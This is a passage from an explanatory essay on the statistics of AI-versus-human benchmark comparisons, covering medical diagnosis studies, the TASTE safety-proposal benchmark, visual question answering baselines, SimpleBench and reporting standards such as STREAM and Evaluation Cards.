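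| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The paper reports significant differences at the first two stages. At admission, o1 was right for only two more patients than the better physician.

With 76 cases, the main weakness is now the first term of the formula, sP/n. The two physicians differed by 5 to 9 points. If doctors' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, picking two at random alone adds a margin of error of about 7 points. The experiment is good evidence that o1 did better than these two doctors when information was scarce, but weaker evidence about doctors in general.

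The task was also narrower than some of the publicity implied. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but called its press release too optimistic. The release claimed that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", but the model and the doctors had only written second opinions. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go. They also dropped the word "superhuman" from the title before publication.

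### Hundreds of cases, with and without reference materials

Microsoft's tests of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, used far more cases. The system simulates a panel of doctors who request information and tests before making a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises, in which a language model releases case details on request. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) report that MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% correctly, compared with 20% for 21 experienced physicians. King and Nori described MAI-DxO's rate as more than four times higher in Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025).

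But the doctors were not allowed to consult colleagues or reference materials (The AI Track, *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Complex Cases*), so the 20% is a poor estimate of what they could do at work.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 improved the human baseline. *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that generalist physicians who could use reference materials got 36.1% of the journal cases right, while MAI-DxO got 83.2%. With this baseline, the headline figure fell from four times as accurate to "more than twice" (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The study also added 325 emergency department records, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%, a ratio of 1.7.

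The result therefore held, though the lead was smaller. The selection of individual cases can't explain a lead of 47 points. Even if the lead had a standard deviation of 50 points across cases, the margin of error would be less than 6 points with 304 cases and about 14 points with 50.

But a large sample doesn't help if all the cases are unusual. The journal publishes cases because they are puzzling, and generalists would refer many such patients to a specialist. MAI-DxO's lead was 14 points smaller on the emergency records, which suggests that the type of case matters. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) compared several models with six physicians on 60 real cases and found a similar pattern. The best models beat the physicians on most cases, but their advantage tended to be on the hard ones. If the same is true in general medicine, even a large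 test of difficult cases overstates AI's lead on the complaints doctors see every day.

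## Judging safety research: 92 pairs and an estimated human score

Research proposals have no answer key, so testing how well AI models judge them requires expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents such a test for AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. In the benchmark, which came out of an Anthropic fellowship program, models must pick which of two proposals an experienced safety researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the team estimates that experts would score 77%.

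### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, and the team settled on 45 questions, including some it had written itself. The model then wrote new proposals, and the team kept three per question, or 135 in all.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded these proposals, four researchers to each question. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and stating how confident they were. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

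A pair of proposals qualified for the benchmark if the same researcher had scored both with "strong" confidence after the discussion and the two scores differed by at least two points. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer different questions in 74 of these pairs and the same question in the other 18.

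The correct answer for each pair is the preference of that one confident researcher. Only six of the ten researchers supplied any, and two of them supplied 65 of the 92 answers. A model's score therefore mostly measures agreement with two people. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their ten researchers may not represent the field.

### Why the set is small

When the researchers worked alone, their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only strong-confidence preferences, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. Baig and colleagues looked for cases where experts agree because, they argue, the right answer is unclear where experts disagree. They collected ratings for 24 more questions but left them out because agreement was much lower.

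A rough calculation supports their choice. Let A be the rate at which two researchers agree, and suppose that all researchers are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. The number of pairs needed to show that a model beats guessing is then proportional to

1 / (2A − 1).

This is about 1.8 when A is 77% and about 17 when A is 53%. By this measure, 92 careful pairs are worth more than 800 pairs labeled by researchers working alone.

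### What 92 pairs can show

Fable 5's published results total 55.5 correct answers out of 92, counting half a point for a pair on which it gave even odds. The Wilson interval runs from 50% to 70%, which excludes 77% but barely excludes the 50% expected from guessing. With 55 correct answers, the interval would have included 50%. An exact two-sided test at the 5% level requires 56 correct answers. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get at least 56 right slightly less than half the time, and would need about 195 pairs to pass the test 80% of the time.

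Even this treats the 92 pairs as independent. Each pair shares a proposal with at least seven others on average, so a model that misjudges one proposal that appears in many pairs can lose several points at once. Fable 5 also refused some of the queries. The team replaced each missing answer with Fable 5's answer to the same query in the other order or at a lower effort setting, or with Claude Opus 4.8's answer if neither was available. This affected about 5% of the results behind the score, enough to matter when a half-point change determines whether the interval includes 50%.

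### Repeated runs

For each pair, the team shows the model the two proposals in both orders, with and without the questions that motivated them, and averages the four resulting probabilities into one verdict. This reduces the effect of order, which shifted one model's probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. The team also repeated identical queries, but only to measure how consistent the models were.

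As with the diagnosis cases, more runs would not have made the benchmark much more precise. If a model answers m pairs r times each, and its score is the average over all runs, the variance of that score is

V/m + W/(mr).

V measures how much the model's probability of being right varies from pair to pair, and W measures the randomness in its answers to the same pair. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on five eighths of all possible pairs and 10% of the time on the rest, so its true accuracy is 60%. One run on 92 pairs gives a margin of error of 10.0 points. Unlimited runs on the same pairs would reduce it only to 7.9 points, because they leave V/m unchanged. One run on twice as many pairs would reduce it to 7.1 points. Baig and colleagues count one verdict per pair and give margins of roughly 10 points, which is the right size if the pairs are independent.

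### The best of 19 models

A model's score is its true accuracy plus luck, so the highest score usually reflects good luck as well as high accuracy. The more models a team tests, the more the top score tends to overstate that model's true accuracy.

The 19 models could have produced this spread of scores without differing in ability. If they had all guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, and the actual figures were 60% and 41%. The standard deviation of the scores was 5.1 points, compared with 5.2 expected from guessing. There is a 52% chance that at least one of 19 independent guessers would get 55 or more pairs right, as the best model did. Real models don't err independently. They tend to like the same proposals, which makes their scores more alike, while proposals that appear in more than one pair make the scores less alike.

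The top-scoring model also changes with the setup. For the headline scores, the team asked models to predict a particular researcher's preference. When it asked for the models' own judgment, Claude Opus 5 and the smaller, older Haiku 4.5 led with 62% each. When models were given examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, Kimi K3 scored 66% and Fable 5 scored 59%. Baig and colleagues did not use that last setup for the benchmark because models seemed to rely on crude rules, such as which techniques each researcher liked.

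The best evidence that Fable 5 has some skill comes from the pairs that answer different questions. With the questions visible, it got 51 of 74 right, or 69%. Random guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts. The result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 38 tests (each model with the questions shown and with them hidden), but narrowly misses significance when the correction also includes the tests on same-question pairs, for a total of 76.

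Using the best human attempt as the baseline can also inflate a human score. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in planning experiments, recruited 24 experts and compares AI with the best expert attempt at each of eight tasks. The best model exceeds this demanding standard. But the best attempt at a task is partly luck, so it overstates what the same expert would usually achieve.

### The November rerun

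Sarah Wang reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) that two of three newer models scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

If three models guessed at random, at least one would score under 50% 84% of the time, so such a score is unremarkable in itself. On a two-sided test, Astra's score is significantly below chance only if it got at most 36 of the 92 pairs (39%) right. Correcting for testing three models lowers that limit to 34. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41%, the lowest score in the original study, was not significantly below chance.

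A score significantly below chance would mean that the model, like the poetry readers, had misread a real difference. In TASTE, this could happen because models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told researchers not to do. On the 18 same-question pairs, 16 of the 19 original models scored below 50% when they could see the question, and four of them got only 4 right. But this bias alone would not make a model's overall score significantly below chance. A model that got 4 of those 18 pairs right and guessed on the other 74 would score about 45%.

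Checking whether a newer model is worse than Fable 5 requires a different test, McNemar's test, because all the models answered the same pairs. The test ignores pairs that both models got right or both got wrong, since these don't show which model is better. Let b be the number of pairs that only Fable 5 got right and c the number that only the newer model got right. If the two models were equally good, b would behave like the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses. The next table takes Fable 5's score as 55 and shows how low the newer model's score must be for the drop to be significant.

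| Pairs that only one model got right (b + c) | Split needed | Newer model's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 45 of 92 (49%) |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 43 of 92 (47%) |
| 46 | 31 to 15 | 39 of 92 (42%) |

The more alike two models' answers are, the smaller the difference the test can detect. A newer model at exactly 50% would have nine fewer correct answers than Fable 5, which is significant only if the two differ on 17 pairs or fewer. Two unrelated guessers would differ on about 46. The two results near chance are therefore weak evidence of a decline. Even a significant drop would probably exaggerate the change, because Fable 5 was chosen for the comparison as the highest of 19 scores.

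The same test applies to the finding that Fable 5 improves with more reasoning. The model scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort, a gain of about 11 pairs. The gain is significant only if no more than about 25 pairs changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

### How the team estimated 77%

Baig and colleagues estimated the human score by simulating a second opinion, rather than having a group of experts take the test that the models took. They did this because the proposals in most pairs answer different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person supplying the answer, then counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. This matched the benchmark's answer 77.4% of the time on 85 pairs. The other seven pairs were ties and were excluded.

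The estimated human score of 77.4% has an interval from 67% to 85% when calculated as a proportion of 85 independent pairs. The estimate also depends on the team's choices. Different ways of limiting how often a proposal appears gave between 70% and 82%. Using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals gave 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. Removing the four most common proposals leaves 52 pairs, on which the human score falls to about 70% and Fable 5's rises to 62%, reducing the gap from 17 points to 8.

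Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low, because researchers use the five-point scale differently. It could also be too high, because the team justified its filters by showing that they increased agreement in the same ratings that produced the 77%, so some of the increase may be luck. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion, though most contributed only a handful of comparisons.

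Published counts allow a paired comparison between people and Fable 5. On 79 pairs, a majority of the simulated second opinions favoured one proposal. This majority matched the benchmark's answer on 63 pairs and contradicted it on 16. Fable 5 was right on 40.5 of the 63 and nine of the 16. Only people were therefore right on 22 or 23 pairs and only the model on nine, a difference with a p-value of 0.02 or 0.03. The human lead is probably real, but a correlation of around 0.05 between pairs that share a proposal would be enough to make it non-significant.

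Disagreement among experts also limits how high any model can score. If two equally reliable researchers agree 77% of the time and make independent mistakes, each picks the proposal that most experts would favour about 87% of the time. A model that always picked that proposal would score about 87%, because the researchers' answers used to score it would be wrong on the other 13% of pairs. If the confident researchers who supplied those answers were more reliable than their colleagues, the limit would be higher.

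In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments but the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but still considered it more principled to give models more reasoning time than to stage a discussion between them. Another reader calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 had produced little reasoning text and had no web search. With more time and resources, both scores might be higher.

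## Visual questions and SimpleBench: one published human number

TASTE explains in detail how it arrived at its human score of 77%. Many benchmarks give a single human percentage with no such explanation. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports introducing benchmarks for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, 28 (27.7%) gave a human score but not the number of participants, and the other 21 stated how many people took part. Only one report mentioned a time limit for its participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

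Kang and colleagues point out that this gap in documentation doesn't show that the human studies were careless. But without those details, nobody can repeat the studies or tell how much their conditions affected the scores.

### The same questions under four conditions

To measure how much conditions matter, the team took 96 items from each of ten benchmarks, 960 in all, and cut each item down to two options. The study had 153 participants, who completed 35,136 trials. One hundred people online and 20 in person each answered 240 two-option items, and the other 33 each answered 192 items with the original options.

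Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement, or for as long as they wanted. They saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Each item received four to nine online answers per condition. The table gives the online results and how many of the 20 models scored higher on the same two-option items.

| Condition | Human accuracy | 95% interval | Models that scored higher |
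|---|---|---|---|
| Brief image, question only afterwards | 66.9% | 65.3% to 68.7% | 13 |
| Brief image, question first | 68.7% | 66.9% to 70.5% | 13 |
| Unhurried viewing, question only afterwards | 75.8% | 73.9% to 77.5% | 7 |
| Unhurried viewing, question first | 81.0% | 79.4% to 82.5% | 6 |

Each interval extends less than two points to either side, but the lowest and highest averages are 14 points apart. The intervals don't account for how long people could look, so a precise human score can still poorly predict how the same people would do under other conditions.

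The difference ranged from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, which tests whether people can pick the right caption, to 24.4 points on RealWorldQA, which uses photographs of everyday scenes.

Seven models beat people who glimpsed the image but did not beat people who read the question first and took their time. Five of the seven scored between 72% and 76%, at least five points from both human averages, too far to be luck. The other two scored 68.9% and 70.0%, and their leads over the glimpse condition are within the margin of error, so "13 of 20" could easily have been 11.

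The comparison of 13 with six also relies on an unusually hard condition, in which people saw the image for 80 milliseconds. Few benchmark creators would report that result as human performance. Between the two unhurried conditions, human accuracy differed by 5.2 points, and the number of models ahead of people changed only from seven to six. The seventh, InternVL2.5-1B, led by 0.1 points. Showing people the question first is fairer, because otherwise they must remember the image, while most of these models process image and question together. Kang and colleagues recommend this condition as the standard reference.

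With so few answers per item, the data are much less informative about single questions. In the paper's example, all five people who had the question first and unlimited time answered correctly, but only one of six did after a glimpse. If all 960 questions were equally difficult and each had that many answers, about six would show a contrast this large by chance.

### Two options or four

The number of answer options also changed the human score. On the 192 items that the team tested in both formats, people who saw the question first and had unlimited time averaged 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original options (four on average). Across the four conditions, accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower with the original options.

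Most of this drop is due to guessing. Suppose people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess the rest. With two options their accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2,

so a score of 73.6% implies that k is 47%. With four options the same people would score 0.47 + 0.53/4, or 60%, close to the observed 57.8%. After a glimpse, the corresponding prediction is 39% and the observed score was 41.1%. People seem to have known about as much in either format, but a human score from two-option questions would look about 16 points too high next to a model's score from four-option ones.

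### Published scores and new ones

Three of the ten benchmarks had published a single figure for human accuracy, which Kang and colleagues could compare with their own results.

| Benchmark | Published human score | New scores, lowest to highest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground (matching captions to images) | 89.5% | 66.5% to 87.5% |
| MMVP (pairs of similar images) | 95.7% | 65.1% to 82.5% |
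| V* (small details in large images) | 98.95% | 47.8% to 60.6% |

Kang and colleagues caution that these comparisons are approximate. The published scores cover each full benchmark in its original format, while the new ones come from 96 sampled items with two options. They also note that the published scores were meant only to show that people could solve the tasks.

For MMVP and V*, however, the difference in format makes the gap harder to explain. MMVP's published score counts a pair of questions only if both answers are right, which is stricter than scoring each question separately. V* originally had more options, so people should have found the two-option version easier. The selection of items can't account for the V* result either. Even if each of the 96 items counted as a single answer, the margin of error around 60.6% would be about ten points, and the gap is 38 points.

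The most likely explanation is that people couldn't see the details. V* asks about small objects in high-resolution images, and the experiment displayed every image between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide, with no way to zoom in. In three of the four conditions, people scored between 48% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. On one V* item, 13 of the 14 models that processed the image and question together answered correctly, but no more than two of five people did in any condition.

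Kang and colleagues therefore warn against treating even the best condition as a ceiling on human performance. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that most people in that condition got wrong. Among the 11 strongest models that process image and question together, 76% of such items came from V*, RealWorldQA or MME-RealWorld, another benchmark with high-resolution images, although these three make up only 30% of all items. The team suggests adding a condition with zoom, which would test this explanation directly.

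The human baseline for V* could be nearly perfect or barely above chance. A model that scored 80% would be far behind people by the published figure and far ahead of them by the new one. Both figures are correct, but they measure performance on different tasks.

### SimpleBench: nine people and a line on a leaderboard

Too few participants can make a human score just as hard to interpret. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Its human baseline is 83.7%, the average score of nine people without specialist knowledge. For a long time, that score topped the leaderboard, and the benchmark's subtitle was "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models".

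In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the models on the SimpleBench leaderboard with 76.4%. In June 2026, Doroshenko's newsletter on benchmark records listed Claude Fable 5's 81.9% as a new record, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%. By September 8, according to the browser company Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led with 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro had 86.5%, both above the human baseline. In a copy of the benchmark's page from late November, the introduction still gave Fable's 81.9% as the top score, but the phrases "Still Surpasses" and "outperforming every tested LLM" were crossed out.

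The nine participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. According to Tabbit, each answered 25 questions, and together they covered every question at least once. That would be 225 answers to 204 questions, so at least 183 questions had only one human answer. If that answer was wrong, we can't tell whether the question is hard, the answer key is faulty or the person made a careless mistake.

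The published 83.7% also doesn't quite match a total of 225 answers, because 188 correct would be 83.6% and 189 would be 84.0%. Perhaps somebody answered more or fewer than 25 questions, or the team dropped some questions later. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, which counts 213 questions instead of 204, calls the baseline provisional.

### How uncertain is an average of nine people?

If individual scores have a standard deviation of s, the 95% margin of error for the average of n people is

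t × s/√n.

For nine people, t is 2.31, compared with about 1.96 for large groups. If s is 10 points, the margin is 2.31 × 10/3, or 7.7 points, so the interval around 83.7% runs from 76% to 91%.

The next table shows how this margin depends on the number of participants and on how much their scores vary. The first column of margins assumes that all participants are equally able, so their scores on 25 questions differ only by luck.

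| People | Standard deviation 7.4 (luck alone) | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | ±5.7 points | ±7.7 points | ±11.5 points |
| 30 | ±2.8 points | ±3.7 points | ±5.6 points |
| 100 | ±1.5 points | ±2.0 points | ±3.0 points |

The actual spread may have been somewhat below 10 points. Tabbit lists the highest human score as 95.4%, 11.7 points above the average. The best of nine people is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 8 points and a margin of about 6. This estimate is rough because it relies on one person's score.

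With a standard deviation of 10, every record from Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 76.4% to Fable 5.1's 86.6% lies inside the human interval. Models may have overtaken the average person of this kind as early as November 2025, or may still have been behind in September 2026. With a standard deviation of 8, the interval runs from about 78% to 90%, and the earliest record inside it is Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%. In both cases, passing the human baseline of 83.7% is not enough to show that models have overtaken the average person. GPT-6 Astra ranked just below that baseline in September, at 83.6%. Each model's score averages five runs on over 200 questions, so the 0.1-point difference is about one answer in a thousand.

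These intervals don't account for bias in how the team found its nine participants, who may have been better or worse at such questions than most people. Models also get a useful hint for trick questions, because the standard prompt that Epoch AI quotes includes the instruction to pick "the most realistic answer". People who didn't get the same hint would be at a disadvantage.

A different summary of the human results would also have changed the date when models passed the human baseline. In 2024, Philip wrote in *Simple Bench*, an early version of the site, that English-speaking people "can score 90%+". By that standard, or by the highest individual score of 95.4%, people were still ahead in September 2026. The forum post *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* argues that anyone who reports a human average must already have the individual scores, and should publish the distribution. For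 SimpleBench that would mean publishing nine scores, and readers could then count how many each model had beaten.

### Evidence that a task is easy

The SimpleBench baseline is much better evidence that ordinary people find the questions easy. Each question has six options, so guessing gives 17% on average, and someone who answers 25 questions needs only eight right to score significantly above chance. At least eight of the nine participants must have reached that cutoff. If two had fallen below it and the other seven had all scored 95.4%, the average would have been at most 80%, which is below the reported average. By the same reasoning, at least seven of the nine got more than half of their questions right. Eight of nine participants scoring significantly above chance is enough to reject the majority null, that at most half of such people can do better than guessing (p = 0.03).

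Benchmark creators can also select easy tasks by judgment. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) required reviewers to confirm that each starting question was easy for people without expertise. A measured baseline, even from a few people, can show whether such a judgment is right.

It can also show a large gap between people and models. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, 42 points below the human average. That gap is more than five times the margin of error with a standard deviation of 10, so nine people were enough to show that the model did poorly on questions that most of them found easy.

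## What a trustworthy report would state

Readers can find the faults in these comparisons only when researchers publish the counts or enough detail to calculate the counts. Recent standards set out what a report should contain, and following any one of them would have exposed some of the faults but not others.

### STREAM's criteria for human baselines

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, the documents in which AI developers describe their tests of a new model. The standard covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Human baselines matter for these benchmarks because developers often treat human experts' performance as the threshold for concern.

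STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all. Three of the criteria apply to any evaluation that includes a human baseline.

| Subject | Needed for partial credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications, including each expert's field | How the team recruited them, and any likely bias, such as taking all of them from one research group |
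| Results | A suitable summary statistic | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that statistic, and any important differences between the human test and the model's |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How the team motivated participants, how long a typical question took, and any problems, such as low effort |

The model report itself must contain all this, even if another organization collected the human data.

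The 28 visual benchmarks that gave a human score without the number of participants would fail the first criterion. The second would require a developer to explain why it used an average or a pooled score, a choice that changed the human result on FrontierMath from 19% to 35%. The third would probably have revealed why people scored 99% on V* in one study and at most 61% in another.

STREAM leaves the choice of uncertainty measure to the evaluator. For the two readers who classified 97% and 99% of personal statements correctly, the interval could start at 33% or at 85% depending on the measure, and either would meet STREAM's criterion. McCaslin and colleagues recommend calculating statistical power before recruiting people, but don't require it.

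Even their example of exemplary reporting omits the individual scores, which would fit on one line. In the example, 15 hypothetical experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. That width implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between individual scores. A model that scored 70% would beat the average, but about five of the 15 experts would probably still score higher. Readers would need the individual scores to check this.

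In the same example, the microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens but 58.3% on questions about delivery mechanisms. If every expert had answered only questions in their own field, the human average might have been close to 71% instead of 62%. STREAM requires developers to disclose such a difference. A fairer comparison would also score the model on each expert's own set of questions.

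Another criterion is that the report states which scores would show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a score below the human novice baseline of 60% is strong evidence of this. But a short test can make a model look safer than it is. A model that gets 28 of 50 questions right scores 56%, but its Wilson interval runs from 42% to 69%. The whole interval is below 60% only if the model gets at most 23 right. The novices' score is also uncertain, so the actual cutoff is even lower.

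### What three developers reported

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM did. The researchers had all helped write the standard, and they sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

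Of the 23 criteria considered, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one evaluation. No report met the other seven, even partly. Individual evaluations met fewer criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

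Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to show what readers were missing. Gemini then appeared to beat experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

One of those comparisons used the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. The experts had to identify every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one, as Reed and colleagues disclose in the figure's caption. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% in the easier, pick-one format and 44% in the harder one, and the older o1 scored 59% and 35%. The comparison therefore probably overstates Gemini's performance relative to the experts. The scores also show o3's improvement over o1 only in the harder format.

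These reports may not represent current practice. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and called for similar assessments of newer models.

### Power, multiple tests and preregistration

In *Evaluation Cards*, a later survey of AI evaluation in general, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information, or about three fields.

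No benchmark in the survey had a link to a preregistration, a public plan made before the test. Some researchers may still have preregistered, because the survey covers only what the team's system had collected. But a reader who relied on that record could not tell planned analyses from ones researchers chose after seeing the results.

Reuel and colleagues also drew up a checklist from 730 recommendations in 52 papers. It covers several things that STREAM's baseline criteria leave out:

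- how the researchers chose the sample size, and the smallest effect they could detect
- how they dealt with multiple comparisons and with optional stopping, which means ending data collection once the result looks good
- which hypotheses and analyses they specified in advance
- whether they treated related observations as independent.

If the report had stated the first point, readers would have known how little the study of six coaches and their training plans could show. If it had stated the second, any claim about the best forecaster would have included the 527 forecasting tests.

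The checklist also covers who provided the human reference, under what conditions, and how comparable those conditions were to the model's. The project's website has fields for only part of the checklist and is limited to information that published documents are likely to contain. It gives no grades or pass marks. Reuel and colleagues wanted to avoid another form for evaluators to fill in by hand, because earlier ones had not been widely adopted.

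For visual tests, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time. They also recommend that people answer the same items as the model, with the same options and scoring, and be able to zoom in if details matter. If they can't, the report should label the human score as limited by the display. The report should also give the image size and resolution, the viewing distance, the number of participants per item, and how much they agreed.

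Agreement among participants matters because an average of 81% could mean that everyone fails the same fifth of the items, or that different people fail different ones. In the first case the items may be faulty or too hard to see, and in the second people may be making occasional mistakes. Under the recommended conditions, participants were unanimous on 45% of items, compared with 22% when they only glimpsed the image and saw the question afterwards.

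### How many people should answer each item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. They studied tests that compare two models by how closely each matches human ratings on matters where people disagree, such as how toxic a comment is.

Existing datasets had too few ratings per item for a direct test, so the team fitted a simulation to them and used it to generate larger datasets. One measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating of an item and people's average rating. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference on this measure took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total. For a fixed number of ratings, fewer items with up to 100 ratings each could be better than more items with fewer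 ratings each.

The best division between items and ratings per item depends on the measure. For a measure that counts the items on which each model is closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item, because a small error in an average rarely changes which model is closer. Homan and colleagues treated ratings of different items as independent, although in practice one person usually rates many items.

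These numbers don't apply directly to a test with an answer key. For average human accuracy, it is better to spread the same number of answers over more items. Suppose a team can afford 600 answers, each from a different person. People are right 70% of the time on average, and the share who solve an item varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. If N items get K answers each, the variance of the human average is

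0.04/N + 0.17/(NK).

The first term comes from differences between items and the second from differences between answers to the same item. Since NK is always 600, the second term is fixed, and only adding items can reduce the first.

| Items | People per item | 95% margin for average accuracy | 95% margin for one item's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | ±3.7 points | no useful estimate |
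| 120 | 5 | ±4.9 points | about ±40 points |
| 60 | 10 | ±6.0 points | about ±28 points |
| 24 | 25 | ±8.7 points | about ±18 points |
| 6 | 100 | ±16 points | about ±9 points |

One answer per item gives the most precise average, so SimpleBench's design was efficient for that purpose, but it revealed little about individual questions. Several answers per item matter more when human opinion is itself the answer key, as in TASTE.

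### Scales for the world's population

Romero and colleagues would replace the single human baseline with their scales based on the world's population. Nine volunteers or 40 mathematicians would then no longer stand for humans in general, and results from different tests would be comparable. The main weakness is that the scales rely on language models' estimates of how people worldwide would do.

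The language model receives an item, the share of test takers who got it right, and descriptions of both the test takers and the target population. It then estimates what share of the target population would get the item right. To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and had them estimate the result for everyone who took the test.

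This worked well on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests. The estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroups' unadjusted results differed from the full sample's by about 7. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The estimates correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results. The language models' adjustments seem to have worsened the ranking of items by difficulty on that test.

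Errors of this size matter more on a logarithmic scale. With base 10, levels 1 and 2 correspond to 10% and 1% of people, a gap of 9 percentage points, which is smaller than the average error on TIMSS. Errors on very hard items may be smaller, but they would have to be much smaller for the higher levels to be meaningful.

The check is also easier than the real task. Each subgroup was part of the sample whose result the model had to estimate, and everyone had taken the same test. A worldwide estimate has to cover people unlike anyone in the sample, and there is no true result to compare it with. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that errors grew with cultural distance.

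The levels also don't yet mean the same thing for different abilities. The team estimates that moving up one level divides the share of people who succeed by about 32 for handling large volumes of material and by about 5 for knowledge, but hardly changes it for comprehension.

Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict how people would answer under each viewing condition. The models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points between conditions, whereas people's changed by 14. Predicting individual answers is a different task from adjusting a known success rate, but the result suggests that simulated people can't replace a measured baseline. Population scales could still help compare existing datasets if reports separate measured results from estimated ones.

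### A reporting list, with an example

The following list combines items from the standards with those missing from the cases. Neither STREAM's baseline criteria nor the Evaluation Cards items on statistics and human performance require individual human scores, an equivalence margin or the date of the human data.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model can find the faulty step in routine laboratory protocols as well as microbiologists can. Its test has 200 two-option items, and 40 microbiologists take part.

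| What to state | The invented study's entry |
|---|---|
| People and conditions | 40 microbiologists with doctorates, recruited through two professional societies. They could use the internet but not AI, and took about five minutes per item. |
| Items per person | 50 each, assigned at random, so every item has ten human answers. The model answered all 200 once, with the same tools. |
| Individual scores | Average 74%, standard deviation 9 points, range 54% to 92%. An appendix lists all 40 scores. The model outscored 23 people on the items they shared. |
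| Cutoff and its power | Beating chance takes 32 of 50, or 37 with a Bonferroni correction for 40 people. Someone with 75% true accuracy reaches these scores 97% and 64% of the time. |
| All tests run | One planned comparison of averages and 40 tests of individuals against chance. Two earlier versions of the model scored 69% and 73%. |
| Pooling rule | The average of individual scores. A pooled score would mostly reflect guessing, because the items have only two options. |
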